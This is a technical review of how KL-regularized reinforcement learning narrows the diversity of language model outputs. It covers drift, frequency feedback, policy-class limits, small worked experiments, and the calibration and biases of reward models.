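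When two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, the optimum splits probability evenly between them. Integrating the exact equation shows that a policy with a 99.9% to 0.1% split takes about 87/β units of time just to return to 90/10, which is 870 units at β = 0.1 and 8,700 at β = 0.01. From a 99.99% to 0.01% split, it takes about 620/β.

Sampling makes the recovery erratic as well as slow. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, generated 16 responses to each prompt at every training step, so an answer with a probability of 0.1% would have a 1.6% chance of appearing among them. Most of the time it would not appear, and its recovery would depend entirely on what happens to the other answers.

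*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example without a KL penalty in which the answers differ in quality. Three answers earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and start with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The second-best answer's logit initially rises more than four times as fast as the best answer's because the second-best answer is five times as common. The policy therefore moves towards the second-best answer, and ordinary policy gradient takes more than 7,000 iterations to escape. Mei and colleagues had compared this starting point with one that swaps the first two probabilities, from which the policy approached the best answer within about 100 iterations.

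Bad answers strengthen this trap by pulling the average reward down, so that the dominant answer scores above average even when a better one exists. Mei and Osband prove that discarding all updates from below-average answers makes the escape time grow only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio, provided that the policy is near a corner and the best answer has a fair share of the remaining probability. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls the same problem a *gravity well*, in which training is first drawn towards the wrong corner and then slows down there.

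A theorem about planning also shows that training can stall at corners. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that finds paths through a graph by choosing one node at a time. With a KL penalty, at any stable point each possible next node has either zero probability or a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(v/β), where v is the chance that the path will turn out to be valid. Nodes that are equally likely to lead to a valid path keep their reference ratio, unless one of them has zero probability. A softmax policy with finite logits can't reach exactly zero, but it can get close enough for the updates to become negligible.

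So at any β, a finite run can end up narrower than its optimum. Sinha and colleagues observed collapse in toy runs with an entropy bonus, which doesn't contradict the convergence theorem. But slow escape only explains why a loss of diversity persists. If a policy starts out broad, another mechanism has to cause the loss by moving the policy near the corner.

### Random drift

The calculations so far use exact gradients. Actual training estimates the gradient from a limited number of responses, and the resulting noise can narrow a policy even when the average update is zero.

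Suppose a policy gives only two answers, A and B, both correct. Each update uses one response, which earns a reward of 1, and the algorithm does not subtract a baseline. If the response is A, the log ratio of A to B rises by 2ηp_B. If it is B, the log ratio falls by 2ηp_A. These changes cancel on average, so the log ratio follows a random walk without drift.

The variance of the walk's steps is 4η²p_Ap_B, which is largest at an even split and shrinks as either answer becomes rare. The policy therefore moves quickly through the middle and slowly near the corners, so after a long time it will probably be giving one answer almost exclusively.

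Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for their planning model. Once the model has reached perfect accuracy without a KL penalty, its expected divergence from an even spread over all valid next nodes never falls from one update to the next. This is because −log p is a convex function of the logits, so random changes to the logits that average to zero raise −log p more than they lower it, on average.

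Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove a similar result for entropy and call the effect *variance accumulation*. They study a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples. Each update has a mean of zero, but the next round of samples comes from the changed model, so the errors build up instead of averaging out. If entropy is a concave function of the parameters over the range of the update, expected entropy falls.

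That condition is restrictive because, with two answers, entropy is concave in the log ratio only while the more likely answer has less than about 82% of the probability. Beyond that point, a small random update slightly raises the expected entropy. The theorem therefore explains how a broad policy begins to narrow, but it does not show that entropy falls at every step until the policy has collapsed. The random walk's behavior near the corners explains the long-run outcome.

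In a variation on the experiment that helps to separate drift from frequency feedback, Huang and colleagues gave every response a reward of −1, so that each sampled answer became less likely. The theory predicts that expected entropy will still fall, because the updates still have a mean of zero, and they report that it did. This is counterintuitive, because penalizing frequent answers most often would seem to spread the policy out.

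They extend the argument to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An ideal update raises the probability of all correct answers by the same factor, which preserves their relative probabilities. Finite samples, the optimizer's approximations and limited numerical precision add noise that changes these relative probabilities. The next update starts from the changed distribution, so the target itself degrades during long training.

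The target in this argument is the current policy restricted to correct answers, whereas the optimum of the KL-penalized objective depends on a fixed reference policy and does not degrade. Variance accumulation can push a policy away from that optimum, but the penalty keeps pulling it back. But if developers replace the reference policy with the current policy partway through training, the accumulated noise becomes part of the new optimum.

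Falling entropy alone isn't evidence of this degradation. Huang and colleagues point out that wrong answers are usually much more varied than correct ones, so accuracy gains reduce total entropy even if the correct answers keep their relative probabilities. In the example with three answers, moving from the reference policy to the optimum lowers entropy from 0.90 to 0.56 nats, while one correct answer stays three times as likely as the other.

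### When the penalty can hold drift back

With a KL penalty, the outcome depends on how strong the noise is relative to β. Return to the two correct answers, and let the reference policy split its probability evenly between them. Write L for the log ratio of A to B. The penalty adds an average change of −2βηp_Ap_B L to each update. If the updates are small, the random walk behaves like a diffusion, and the long-run probability density of L is proportional to

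exp(−βL² / (2η)) / (p_A p_B)

The exponential raises the density near an even split, while the denominator raises it near the corners, where the walk moves slowly. If β is greater than η/2, the even split is the most likely state. If β is smaller, the density has two peaks, one on each side of the even split, and for very small β they lie near L = ±η/β.

With a step size η of 0.1, a β of 0.1 keeps the policy near an even split between the two answers. At β = 0.01, the policy is most likely to favor one answer or the other by about 22,000 to 1, even though the optimum is still an even split. Averaging each update over 16 responses divides its variance by 16, which here has the same effect as dividing η by 16. The even split is then the most likely state again, even at β = 0.01. These step sizes apply directly to logits and can't be compared with a language model's learning rate, but noise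 and β should oppose each other in the same way in larger models.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward weakens drift further. If every response earns 1 and the algorithm subtracts the average reward, the updates are exactly zero. The updates can also be zero at the optimum when rewards are unequal. If the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from each response's reward, as is common in RLHF, all responses have the same penalized reward at the optimum. An accurate baseline cancels that reward, so the noise in the updates vanishes there. Huang and colleagues found that baselines of the kind used in current algorithms reduced the loss of entropy in their runs. Drift is therefore a stronger explanation for long training with little or no KL penalty than for RLHF with a substantial penalty and a good baseline.

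Other features of practical algorithms can move a policy away from the optimum. Examples are clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a probability; step sizes too large for the gradient to remain accurate; and the reuse of samples from an earlier version of the policy.

### What different random seeds should show

These mechanisms should produce different results when training is repeated. Suppose a researcher trains the same model several times with the same reward model and β, changing only the random seed that determines which responses the policy samples. If the optimum is sharp and training reaches it, every run should end with the same dominant answer, because the objective has only one optimum. If the policy instead drifts among equally good answers, the dominant answer should vary between runs, though an answer that starts out more likely should become dominant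 more often.

If the winner varies between runs, at least some of the runs must have missed the optimum. But a consistent winner doesn't show that the runs reached it, because frequency feedback also makes the same answer win every time if that answer starts with a clear lead, even if the optimum is not sharp. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the scores. A sharp optimum favors the answer with the largest value of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), whereas frequency feedback among equally good answers favors the one that started out most common. The clearest test uses a common answer and a rare one with a slightly higher reward, with β small enough that the optimum strongly favors the rare one.

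The seed test also requires the same reward model in every run, because training a new one each time would change the scores and could change which answer the optimum favors.

### When the model cannot represent the optimum

The policy-class limit can also make a policy narrow, even with a perfect optimizer. Dymetman explains the part that β plays in this by comparing two policies, π and π′, under a verifiable reward. The objective favors π′ when

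success rate of π′ − success rate of π > β × [KL(π′ ‖ ref) − KL(π ‖ ref)]

As β shrinks, the right-hand side goes to zero and only the success rates matter.

In his five-response toy case, Dymetman compares the narrow hand-picked policy with one that keeps the correct responses in their reference proportions. The narrow policy succeeds 98% of the time and diverges from the reference policy by 1.22 nats, while the other succeeds 93% of the time and diverges by 0.44 nats. By the inequality, the narrow policy scores higher whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. Both score lower than the true optimum, which is broad and succeeds almost every time at such a β. But if the model could represent only these two policies, lowering β below that threshold would make training choose the narrow one.

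As a rough rule for larger problems, if a policy that always succeeds keeps only one in k of the correct answers, measured by reference probability, its KL divergence rises by log k. This lowers the objective by β log k. At β = 0.01, dropping nine tenths of the correct answers lowers the objective by 0.023, so narrowing improves the objective overall if it raises the success rate by more than 2.3 percentage points. At β = 0.1, it would have to raise the success rate by 23 points. This tradeoff could easily arise at the smaller β for a model that can learn one method reliably but makes occasional mistakes when it varies its approach.

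Unlike slow escape, this kind of narrowing does not go away with longer training. It also does not require noise, so it can appear with exact gradients and large batches. Whether different seeds will produce the same policy is harder to predict. If one narrow policy scores clearly better than the rest, a good optimizer should find it every time, but if several score almost equally well, different runs may settle on different ones.

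Shared parameters can also narrow a policy on prompts it wasn't trained on. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, a strategy's probability on a new prompt depends on how many similar training prompts it worked for. Suppose two strategies would both work for the new prompt, but one worked for ten training prompts and the other for nine, all equally similar to the new one. As β goes to zero, the first strategy takes all the probability, even if the reference policy preferred the second. The optimum for the new prompt would keep both strategies in their reference proportions. A researcher who measures diversity on new prompts could therefore find a policy narrower than the optimum, even if training had reached the optimum on every training prompt.

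## Experiments small enough for the optimum to be known

On a small enough problem, a researcher can list every possible response, calculate the optimum exactly and compare it with the trained policy. Any difference comes from the training or the model, because the optimum is exactly what the objective specifies.

### A model that cannot represent the optimum

Dymetman built an experiment from his example of the policy-class limit, in which a response is correct when its first and last tokens match. Each response has three tokens, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences, nine of them correct. The reference policy's probabilities for each token depend on all the earlier tokens. They are random and mildly uneven, and about 35% of the policy's responses are correct. The trained policy is a *bigram* model, whose probabilities for each token depend only on the token before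 it.

Because there were so few sequences, Dymetman could calculate the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples, which rules out random drift. He trained the model for 8,000 steps at each of several values of β. The table compares the results with the optimum, whose entropy can be approximated from his formulas for verifiable rewards and the entropies he reports.

| 1/β | Entropy of the optimum (nats) | Entropy of the trained policy (nats) | Most likely sequences in the trained policy |
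|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.52 | (0, 0, 0) 37%, the rest widely spread |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.10 | (0, 0, 0) 63%, (1, 1, 1) 20%, (2, 2, 2) 14% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.22 | (0, 0, 0) 97% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.06 | (0, 0, 0) 99.3% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.04 | (0, 0, 0) 99.6% |

The reference policy's entropy is about 3.1 nats. At 1/β = 10, the optimum has lost about 1.1 nats, and the trained policy has lost 1.8 more than that. The optimum loses entropy only by dropping wrong sequences, since it keeps the nine correct ones in their reference proportions. The trained policy has almost completely dropped eight of the nine correct sequences.

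The result held when Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference policies. At 1/β = 50, the trained policies were right 99.6% of the time on average, and their entropy had a mean of 0.23 nats and a standard deviation of 0.27 nats, so at least one policy still regularly produced more than one sequence.

The policy-class limit explains only part of this collapse, although Dymetman presents the collapse as an effect of that limit. A bigram model can be right every time only if the middle token identifies the first one. There are three possible middle tokens, so such a model can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences, and its entropy is at most log 3, or 1.10 nats. At very small β, the best bigram policy is right nearly every time, so the policy-class limit lowers the entropy from 2.0 nats to at most about 1.1, whereas the trained policy's entropy fell to 0.04.

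The rest is an optimization gap. A policy that produced (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) in their reference proportions would be right as often as one that produced only (0, 0, 0), and it would score higher because it would stay closer to the reference policy. But the incentive to find it is weak. If (0, 0, 0) has about two thirds of the three sequences' combined reference probability, as its share at 1/β = 5 suggests, the broader policy scores higher by only about 0.4β, or 0.004 at 1/β = 100.

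The model may also have been stuck. At 1/β = 10, its next most likely sequences were (0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which suggests that it had learned to end with 0 after most middle tokens. If so, starting with 1 would usually have led to a wrong answer. To benefit from a second repeated sequence, the model would have had to change several choices at once.

More diverse bigram policies exist, but they are often wrong. Dymetman also computed the bigram policy that best covers the correct sequences, as measured by the forward KL divergence from the reference policy restricted to correct answers. Its sequences are correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference policy's. As he points out, the bigram family can therefore get much closer to the correct sequences' distribution than the trained policy did, but only by giving up most of the accuracy that training is meant to produce.

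### The same task without the policy-class limit

Dymetman then replaced the bigram model with a trigram model, which conditions on both earlier tokens and can represent the optimum exactly. Exact gradient ascent from the reference policy still collapsed at small β. He gives no figures for these runs but reports that the collapse was much milder when he started from a policy already trained at a moderate β.

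This is the clearest case of overshoot among these experiments. The optimum is broad, the model can represent it, and the gradients contain no noise, so the only remaining explanation is the training path. The warm start confirms this because it changes only the starting point.

Dymetman's explanation is that the steep early gain in accuracy brings the policy close to giving a single answer before it can approach the optimum. This fits the theory of frequency feedback, in which common correct answers gain probability relative to rarer ones only while the model still gives wrong answers. A policy trained at a moderate β has already made most of the gain in accuracy, under a penalty strong enough to keep the correct answers near their reference proportions. When β then falls, little gain in accuracy remains to change those proportions.

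Longer training should eventually undo the trigram model's collapse, but a narrow policy can be very slow to broaden again. Dymetman's bigram runs used 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, or 800 units of time. In the earlier example with two equally good answers, getting from 99.9% back to 90% took longer than that, even at β = 0.1. If his trigram runs were as long as the bigram runs, they probably ended before the model could recover.

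### Simulations that reach the optimum

Training can reach the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a simulated policy that chooses one of 100 tokens and has a separate logit for each. After 3,000 steps with 32 samples per step, its distribution behaved as the formula for the optimum predicts.

In one simulation, two groups of tokens earned high rewards, peaking at 0.75 and 1.0. The reference policy made the lower-scoring peak about 6.7 times as likely as the higher-scoring one. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at a β of about 0.13. At β = 0.15 the lower-scoring peak should still lead by about 1.3 to 1, and at β = 0.1 the higher-scoring one should lead by 1.8 to 1. The trained policies switched to favoring the higher-scoring peak between these two values. At β = 0.01 the predicted odds favor that peak by about ten billion to one, so a narrow policy is optimal there.

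In another simulation, two answers earned the same reward, but the reference policy made one of them 15 times as likely as the other. The final policy kept that ratio, as the optimal policy would.

The starting point may explain why these runs succeeded where Dymetman's failed. GX-Chen and colleagues started from a uniform distribution over the tokens, whereas RLHF starts from the reference policy. With a uniform start, two equally good answers are equally common and receive equal updates on average, so frequency feedback has no initial difference to amplify. Starting from the reference policy would have made one answer 15 times as common as the other.

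The simulations used the Adam optimizer, which may also have helped them reach the optimum. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. When every answer has its own logit, this partly makes up for the smaller updates that rare answers receive. The benefit is less certain in a language model, where many answers share parameters. The simulations show that training can reach a sharp optimum, but they don't include the conditions most likely to cause overshoot.

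### A language model choosing between 1 and 2

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. They asked it to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and write its choice in a fixed format. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model several times with different random seeds and values of β between 0.001 and 0.03.

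Most runs earned almost the full reward. All but one of the runs with the standard objective ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favored before training.

Because both answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio between them at every β. The relevant ratio is that between correctly formatted 1s and correctly formatted 2s, since training removes the badly formatted ones. GX-Chen and colleagues do not state it, but simple arithmetic shows how lopsided it would have to be for the optimum to look like a collapse:

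| Share of 1s among valid answers, in the reference policy and the optimum | Entropy (nats) | Expected number of 2s in 500 valid answers | Chance of no 2s in 500 valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 50 | about 10⁻²³ |
| 99% | 0.06 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.5 | 61% |

The optimum would produce only 1s if the model already gave 1 well over 99% of the time. If the model gave 2 even 10% of the time, the collapsed runs were far narrower than the optimum.

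All the runs had the same optimal split, so comparing them gives evidence that does not depend on the missing ratio. The run that kept both answers missed the optimum if the reference policy was extremely lopsided, and all the other runs missed it if the policy was not. Most of the collapsed runs reportedly ended on 1, which implies that some ended on 2. Those runs can't have reached the optimum, because they reversed the reference policy's preference.

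There is also indirect evidence that 2 was not extremely rare at the start. When GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the reward to favor the less likely answer, the model learned in many runs to give 1 and 2 almost equally often. The adjustment can only affect answers the model produces during training, so 2 must have appeared often enough to be reinforced. These runs also show that the model can represent a nearly even split, so the policy-class limit is an unlikely cause of the collapse.

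Using the wrong KL penalty would not explain the result either. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some popular implementations may estimate the forward KL divergence when their developers meant to use the reverse. But with both divergences, the optimum keeps the reference model's probability ratio between equally rewarded answers.

An optimization gap therefore most likely caused the excess concentration, although GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective caused it. Frequency feedback would make 1 win most of the time, and sampling noise could let 2 win occasionally.

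### Comparisons with the wrong target

Sinha and colleagues report a similar collapse on a *hyper-grid*, a grid in which the policy starts at one corner and repeatedly either steps along one axis or stops. The reward depends only on where it stops. In two dimensions, the reward is highest, at 2.6, in four separate regions. It is 0.6 in the area around each region and 0.1 everywhere else.

They trained policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of the others in its group. Although they added an entropy bonus, the policy put most of its probability on one of the four regions. FlowRL, a method designed to match the distribution of rewards instead of maximizing them, collapsed in the same way. Their proposed correction, dividing each reward by how often the policy reached that outcome, brought back all four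 regions.

Success is measured by the policy's distance from a distribution proportional to reward. The correction reduced this distance from 0.028 to 0.003 in two dimensions, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in four. This target is not the optimum of the objective GRPO was maximizing, however, so a policy at that optimum would still be some distance from the target. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the optimum depends on exp(reward/α). A distribution proportional to reward makes a cell in the best regions 26 times as likely as an ordinary cell, and a cell in the surrounding areas 6 times as likely. Matching the first ratio requires an α of about 0.77 and matching the second requires about 0.28, so no value of α makes the optimum match the target.

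Even the concentration on a single region could come partly from the objective. If the bonus rewards variety in the paths the policy takes, the optimal policy gives equally rewarded paths equal probability, so it ends up more often in places that more paths lead to. In a two-dimensional grid, there are 2 ways to reach the cell one step along each axis, but 924 ways to reach the cell six steps along each. An optimal policy could therefore reach a distant region hundreds of times as often as a near one, even though all four regions earn the same reward.

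Another of their grid experiments is a better test because it has only two rewarded outcomes, both with the same reward, and they report that 35 paths lead to one and 7 to the other. If the entropy bonus applies to paths, the optimum splits the two outcomes about 83% to 17%. If it applies to outcomes, the split is even. Neither split depends on the size of the bonus. Under GRPO, the policy reached both outcomes early in training but ended up reaching the first nearly 100% of the time, so it was narrower than either optimum.

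This loss could not have shown up in the reward, since both outcomes earned the same amount. The solvable model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly uses one equation for the total share of wrong answers and treats competition among the correct ones separately.

The choice of target also matters when researchers compare policy-gradient training with GFlowNets, which Hu and colleagues applied to language models in 2023. A GFlowNet is designed to sample answers in proportion to their reward. Suppose a model has to name a random number and every valid number earns the same reward. The target for a GFlowNet trained on that reward alone gives every valid number the same probability, whereas the KL-regularized optimum keeps the reference policy's bias toward some numbers. The GFlowNet would give more even results even if both methods reached their targets exactly, so its greater diversity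 would not show that policy-gradient training had overshot.

Sinha and colleagues also used HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with several valid answers, all of which can be listed. One problem, for example, asks for a diagram of causes and effects that fits the results of a few interventions. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with GRPO, using a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for any valid answer. Samples from the trained model covered 16% of the valid answers to the causal problems, 32% for problems about three-dimensional structures, and 9.5% for problems about logical expressions.

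These figures alone do not show overshoot, because Gemma may have favored a few answers before training. At small β, a researcher could sample from the optimum by generating answers with the untrained model and discarding the invalid ones. Sinha and colleagues instead compare GRPO with other training methods, so their recovery rates do not show whether Gemma started with little diversity or lost it during training.

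### From small problems to RLHF

These results show that training can overshoot, at least with verifiable rewards and a small β. They are less informative about ordinary RLHF because most of the clear cases use equal rewards. Equal rewards make any change in the ratio between two good answers easy to recognize as a departure from the optimum, but they also remove the reward gaps that the sharp-optimum account depends on. Experiments with equal rewards therefore can't show how much of the narrowing is due to overshoot when a reward model scores every response differently.

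Small losses of diversity can add up over a long response, which an experiment with one-digit answers doesn't show. Suppose a response involves 50 independent choices between two equally good options, and training shifts each choice from 50/50 to 60/40. The chance that two responses match on any one choice rises from 50% to 52%, but the chance that they match on all 50 becomes about seven times as high. A researcher testing a single choice might dismiss the shift as noise, even though the 50 shifts together remove about one nat of entropy from the complete response.

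RLHF does not always produce the near-total collapse seen in a small task. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations with a learned reward model, and generated ten responses to each prompt in a separate test set. Before training, the ten responses contained an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer. After training with each of two standard algorithms, they contained 3.96 and 3.88, with standard errors of about 0.25, although the average reward on the training data had risen from 10.9 to 14.8 and 15.6. Another measure of diversity, based on differences in meaning, fell by about 12%. The optimum for this task is unknown, so these small losses could mean that the optimum was broad or that training stopped well before reaching a sharp one. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare the reward gaps between the different kinds of answer with β.

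## Measurements of reward gaps, reward-model confidence and the KL penalty in use

In practice, the sharpness of the optimum depends on how much scores differ between responses to the same prompt, whether people's preferences justify those differences, and how strongly the KL penalty acts during training. The measurements come from different models and datasets, so they allow a rough estimate of sharpness but not a calculation for any one system.

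### The KL coefficient and the spread of scores

Researchers use values of β that differ by a factor of a thousand. GX-Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 when they trained a model to pick 1 or 2. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared ways of implementing the KL penalty, using values from 0.05 to 1 on mathematics problems and 0.005 in a setup that trained on responses from outdated versions of the policy. In their stable mathematics runs, a smaller β led to higher accuracy, which gives developers a reason to keep the penalty weak. They also cite Yu and colleagues, who argue for training on reasoning problems with no KL penalty.

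All of these experiments used verifiable rewards, where the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1. Reward-model scores have no fixed scale, so the relevant quantity is β relative to σ, the standard deviation of the scores among the reference policy's responses to one prompt.

Human disagreement gives an estimate of σ on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the 37% disagreement among HH-RLHF's raters is the chance that two of them choose differently, and the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a σ of about 1. This estimate is rough, because the responses in HH-RLHF don't all come from one reference policy and a particular reward model's score gaps may be larger or smaller than people's preferences imply.

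With a normal distribution of scores, the optimum is easy to calculate. Let the mean be μ. Multiplying the distribution by exp(r/β) adds r/β to its exponent, −(r − μ)²/(2σ²), and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same σ and a mean of μ + σ²/β. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so

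KL(opt ‖ ref) = σ² / (2β²)

This is also the divergence between the two policies, because the optimum reweights responses only according to their scores.

| β | Rise in average reward for σ = 1 (standard deviations) | KL for σ = 1 (nats) | Rise in average reward for σ = 0.2 (standard deviations) | KL for σ = 0.2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
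| 0.01 | 100 | 5,000 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 200 | 20,000 |

The largest of these numbers can't be right. If a policy always gives the same 200-token response, and the reference policy assigns each of those tokens a probability of one half, its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 139 nats. To reach 5,000 nats, it would have to produce tokens to which the reference policy assigns almost no probability.

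The normal distribution is also untested that far from the mean. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, generated 16,000 short texts with Llama 7B-chat and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. But a sample of that size reaches only about 4 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, a score 10 standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 10²³ responses. Each text also began with five random tokens instead of a shared prompt, so the scores reflect differences between prompts as well as between responses.

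The formula puts the optimal policy's average score σ²/β above the mean, which cannot hold when β is too small. If the reference policy has N equally likely responses whose scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the best of them scores roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Once β falls below about σ/√(2 log N), no response scores as high as the formula's average, and the optimal policy concentrates on the few best responses.

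For complete texts, this threshold can be low. A reference policy with 200 nats of entropy has about e²⁰⁰ effective responses, so the optimal policy doesn't concentrate on a few responses until β falls below 0.05σ. At σ = 1 and β = 0.1, it loses 50 of the 200 nats, which leaves about e¹⁵⁰ effective responses.

The threshold is much higher for kinds of answer. With 100 equally likely kinds, the optimum concentrates on a few of them once β is below about a third of the spread between kinds. A policy could therefore lose most of its variety in substance while still varying its wording. Predicting this requires separating the variation in scores between kinds from the variation among wordings of the same kind. If every kind has the same distribution of scores among its wordings, the variation in wording does not change the balance between kinds.

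The formula can still serve as a check on a training run. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others, the average training reward rose by 4.6 points. If the policy had reached the Gaussian optimum, σ²/β would equal 4.6, so σ would be about 0.68 at β = 0.1 or 0.21 at β = 0.01. A larger spread σ would mean that the policy stopped short of the optimum. They don't report the spread for each prompt, but anyone with the untrained model and the reward model could estimate it from a few dozen responses per prompt.

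### Whether reward models exaggerate preferences

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still get the gaps between them wrong. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to preserve the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. That is enough for picking the best of several responses, but RLHF also depends on the size of the gaps, since doubling every gap squares the factor exp(reward gap/β).

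The usual way of fitting a reward model can widen reward gaps without limit. Lambert describes the loss as the negative log-probability of the recorded choice. If the dataset contains only one choice for a pair of responses, this loss falls from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, and keeps falling as the gap grows. Azar and colleagues argued in 2023 that near-deterministic preferences drive fitted rewards apart in this way. If the gap is infinite, the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability at any finite β.

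A single recorded choice looks deterministic even if people would split 60/40 on that pair. In practice, the reward gaps stay finite because the network shares parameters between similar pairs, whose labels often contradict each other, and because developers stop training before the network memorizes every label. The argument therefore explains why reward models may become overconfident, but not how overconfident they are.

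Measuring this requires a test of *calibration*. If a reward model is calibrated, people choose the favored response in 75% of the pairs for which it predicts a 75% preference. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, which has four responses to each prompt. They turned the four scores into probabilities that each response is the best, sorted the predictions into bins, and averaged the difference between predicted and actual frequencies. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions.

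This is weak evidence about the gaps that matter for diversity. The benchmark has a correct answer for each prompt, so a reward model can be well calibrated on it while exaggerating preferences between two acceptable answers. The average also leaves out the direction of the error, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or too cautious. Thies and colleagues had to exclude the benchmark's "Ties" category, where several answers are equally acceptable, because their test requires a single winner.

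A reward model can also be well calibrated on average but far off on individual pairs. Suppose people split 95/5 on one pair and 55/45 on another, and the model predicts 75/25 for both. Its predictions are right on average, but at β = 0.1, with a reference policy that favors neither response, the optimal policy's odds of producing the preferred response in the second pair are 59,049 to 1, instead of the roughly 7 to 1 that the true split would give.

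*Diverging Preferences* (2024) criticizes standard reward models for clearly favoring one response even when annotators disagree. It attributes much of that disagreement to differences in perspective rather than random error. A good reward model would give the two responses in such a pair similar scores. If a reward model clearly favors one instead, the policy that maximizes reward serves one group of people.

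Some preferences have no correct reward gap. Suppose people prefer A to B by 60/40 and B to C by 60/40, but A to C by 90/10. Given the first two preferences, the Bradley-Terry formula implies about 69/31 for A over C, so no set of scores fits all three. If the training data consist mostly of comparisons between A and B, the fitted model will predict about 60/40 for that pair. If they consist mostly of comparisons with C, it will predict about 86/14. At β = 0.1, this changes the odds of A over B from 58 to 1 to about 60 million to 1. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that, in general, when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting rewards depend on which responses were sampled for comparison.

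Training several reward models on the same data can reveal which gaps are unstable. If the models' errors are independent of the true rewards and have a standard deviation of τ, a single model's scores have a variance of σ² + τ², where σ is now the standard deviation of the true rewards. In the Gaussian case, the errors account for a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the optimum's KL divergence. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, that is 20%. Averaging the scores of five such models reduces the share to about 5% if their errors are independent of each other. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the models share, so the models can agree on a preference that people don't have.

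Thies and colleagues cite a different use of ensembles by Halpern and colleagues, who fit a set of reward functions so that their combined predictions match how annotators split. This preserves the disagreement between annotators, which would be lost if the scores were averaged into one reward.

### Typicality bias and spurious preferences

A large reward gap is sometimes appropriate. If nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, the reward model should score the correct one much higher, and the optimal policy should drop the wrong one. Large gaps are a concern when they come from features that people don't care about, or that they wouldn't want to decide between equally good answers.

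*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports reward models that favor responses stating high confidence. One of its tests appended random confidence scores to the responses, so the scores carried no information about quality. A bias like this narrows the range of confidence that the optimal policy expresses, but it need not reduce the variety of content, because answers of every kind can claim to be certain.

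A bias towards typical text would reduce the variety of content more directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favor familiar wording and model the reward as

r(y) = true reward(y) + α log ref(y) + noise

where the noise is the same for all responses to a prompt. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

opt(y) ∝ ref(y)^γ × exp(true reward(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

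If α is positive, γ is greater than 1. Among equally good answers, typicality bias then makes the optimal policy give the more common ones a larger share of the probability than the reference policy does.

Zhang and colleagues measured α with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and tested whether raters found the more typical response more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

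Zhang and colleagues fitted α = 0.57 to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so the exponent for responses of T tokens is γ = 1 + α/(βT). Putting 0.57 into the formula without dividing by T would overstate the effect. At β = 0.1 it would give γ = 6.7, and an answer twice as likely as another under the reference policy would become about 100 times as likely. With the division, γ at β = 0.1 is 2.1 for a 5-token answer but only 1.06 for a 100-token answer. At β = 0.001 it is 6.7 even for 100 tokens. The bias could therefore matter a great deal for short answers or a very weak penalty, and rather little for long answers under a moderate one. These figures assume that the reward model used in training has the same scale as the fitted one.

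Part of the measured bias α could also reflect real differences in quality. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness or tone, and a language model may assign the clearer one a higher probability. A tighter test would have people compare responses that differ only in how conventional they are.

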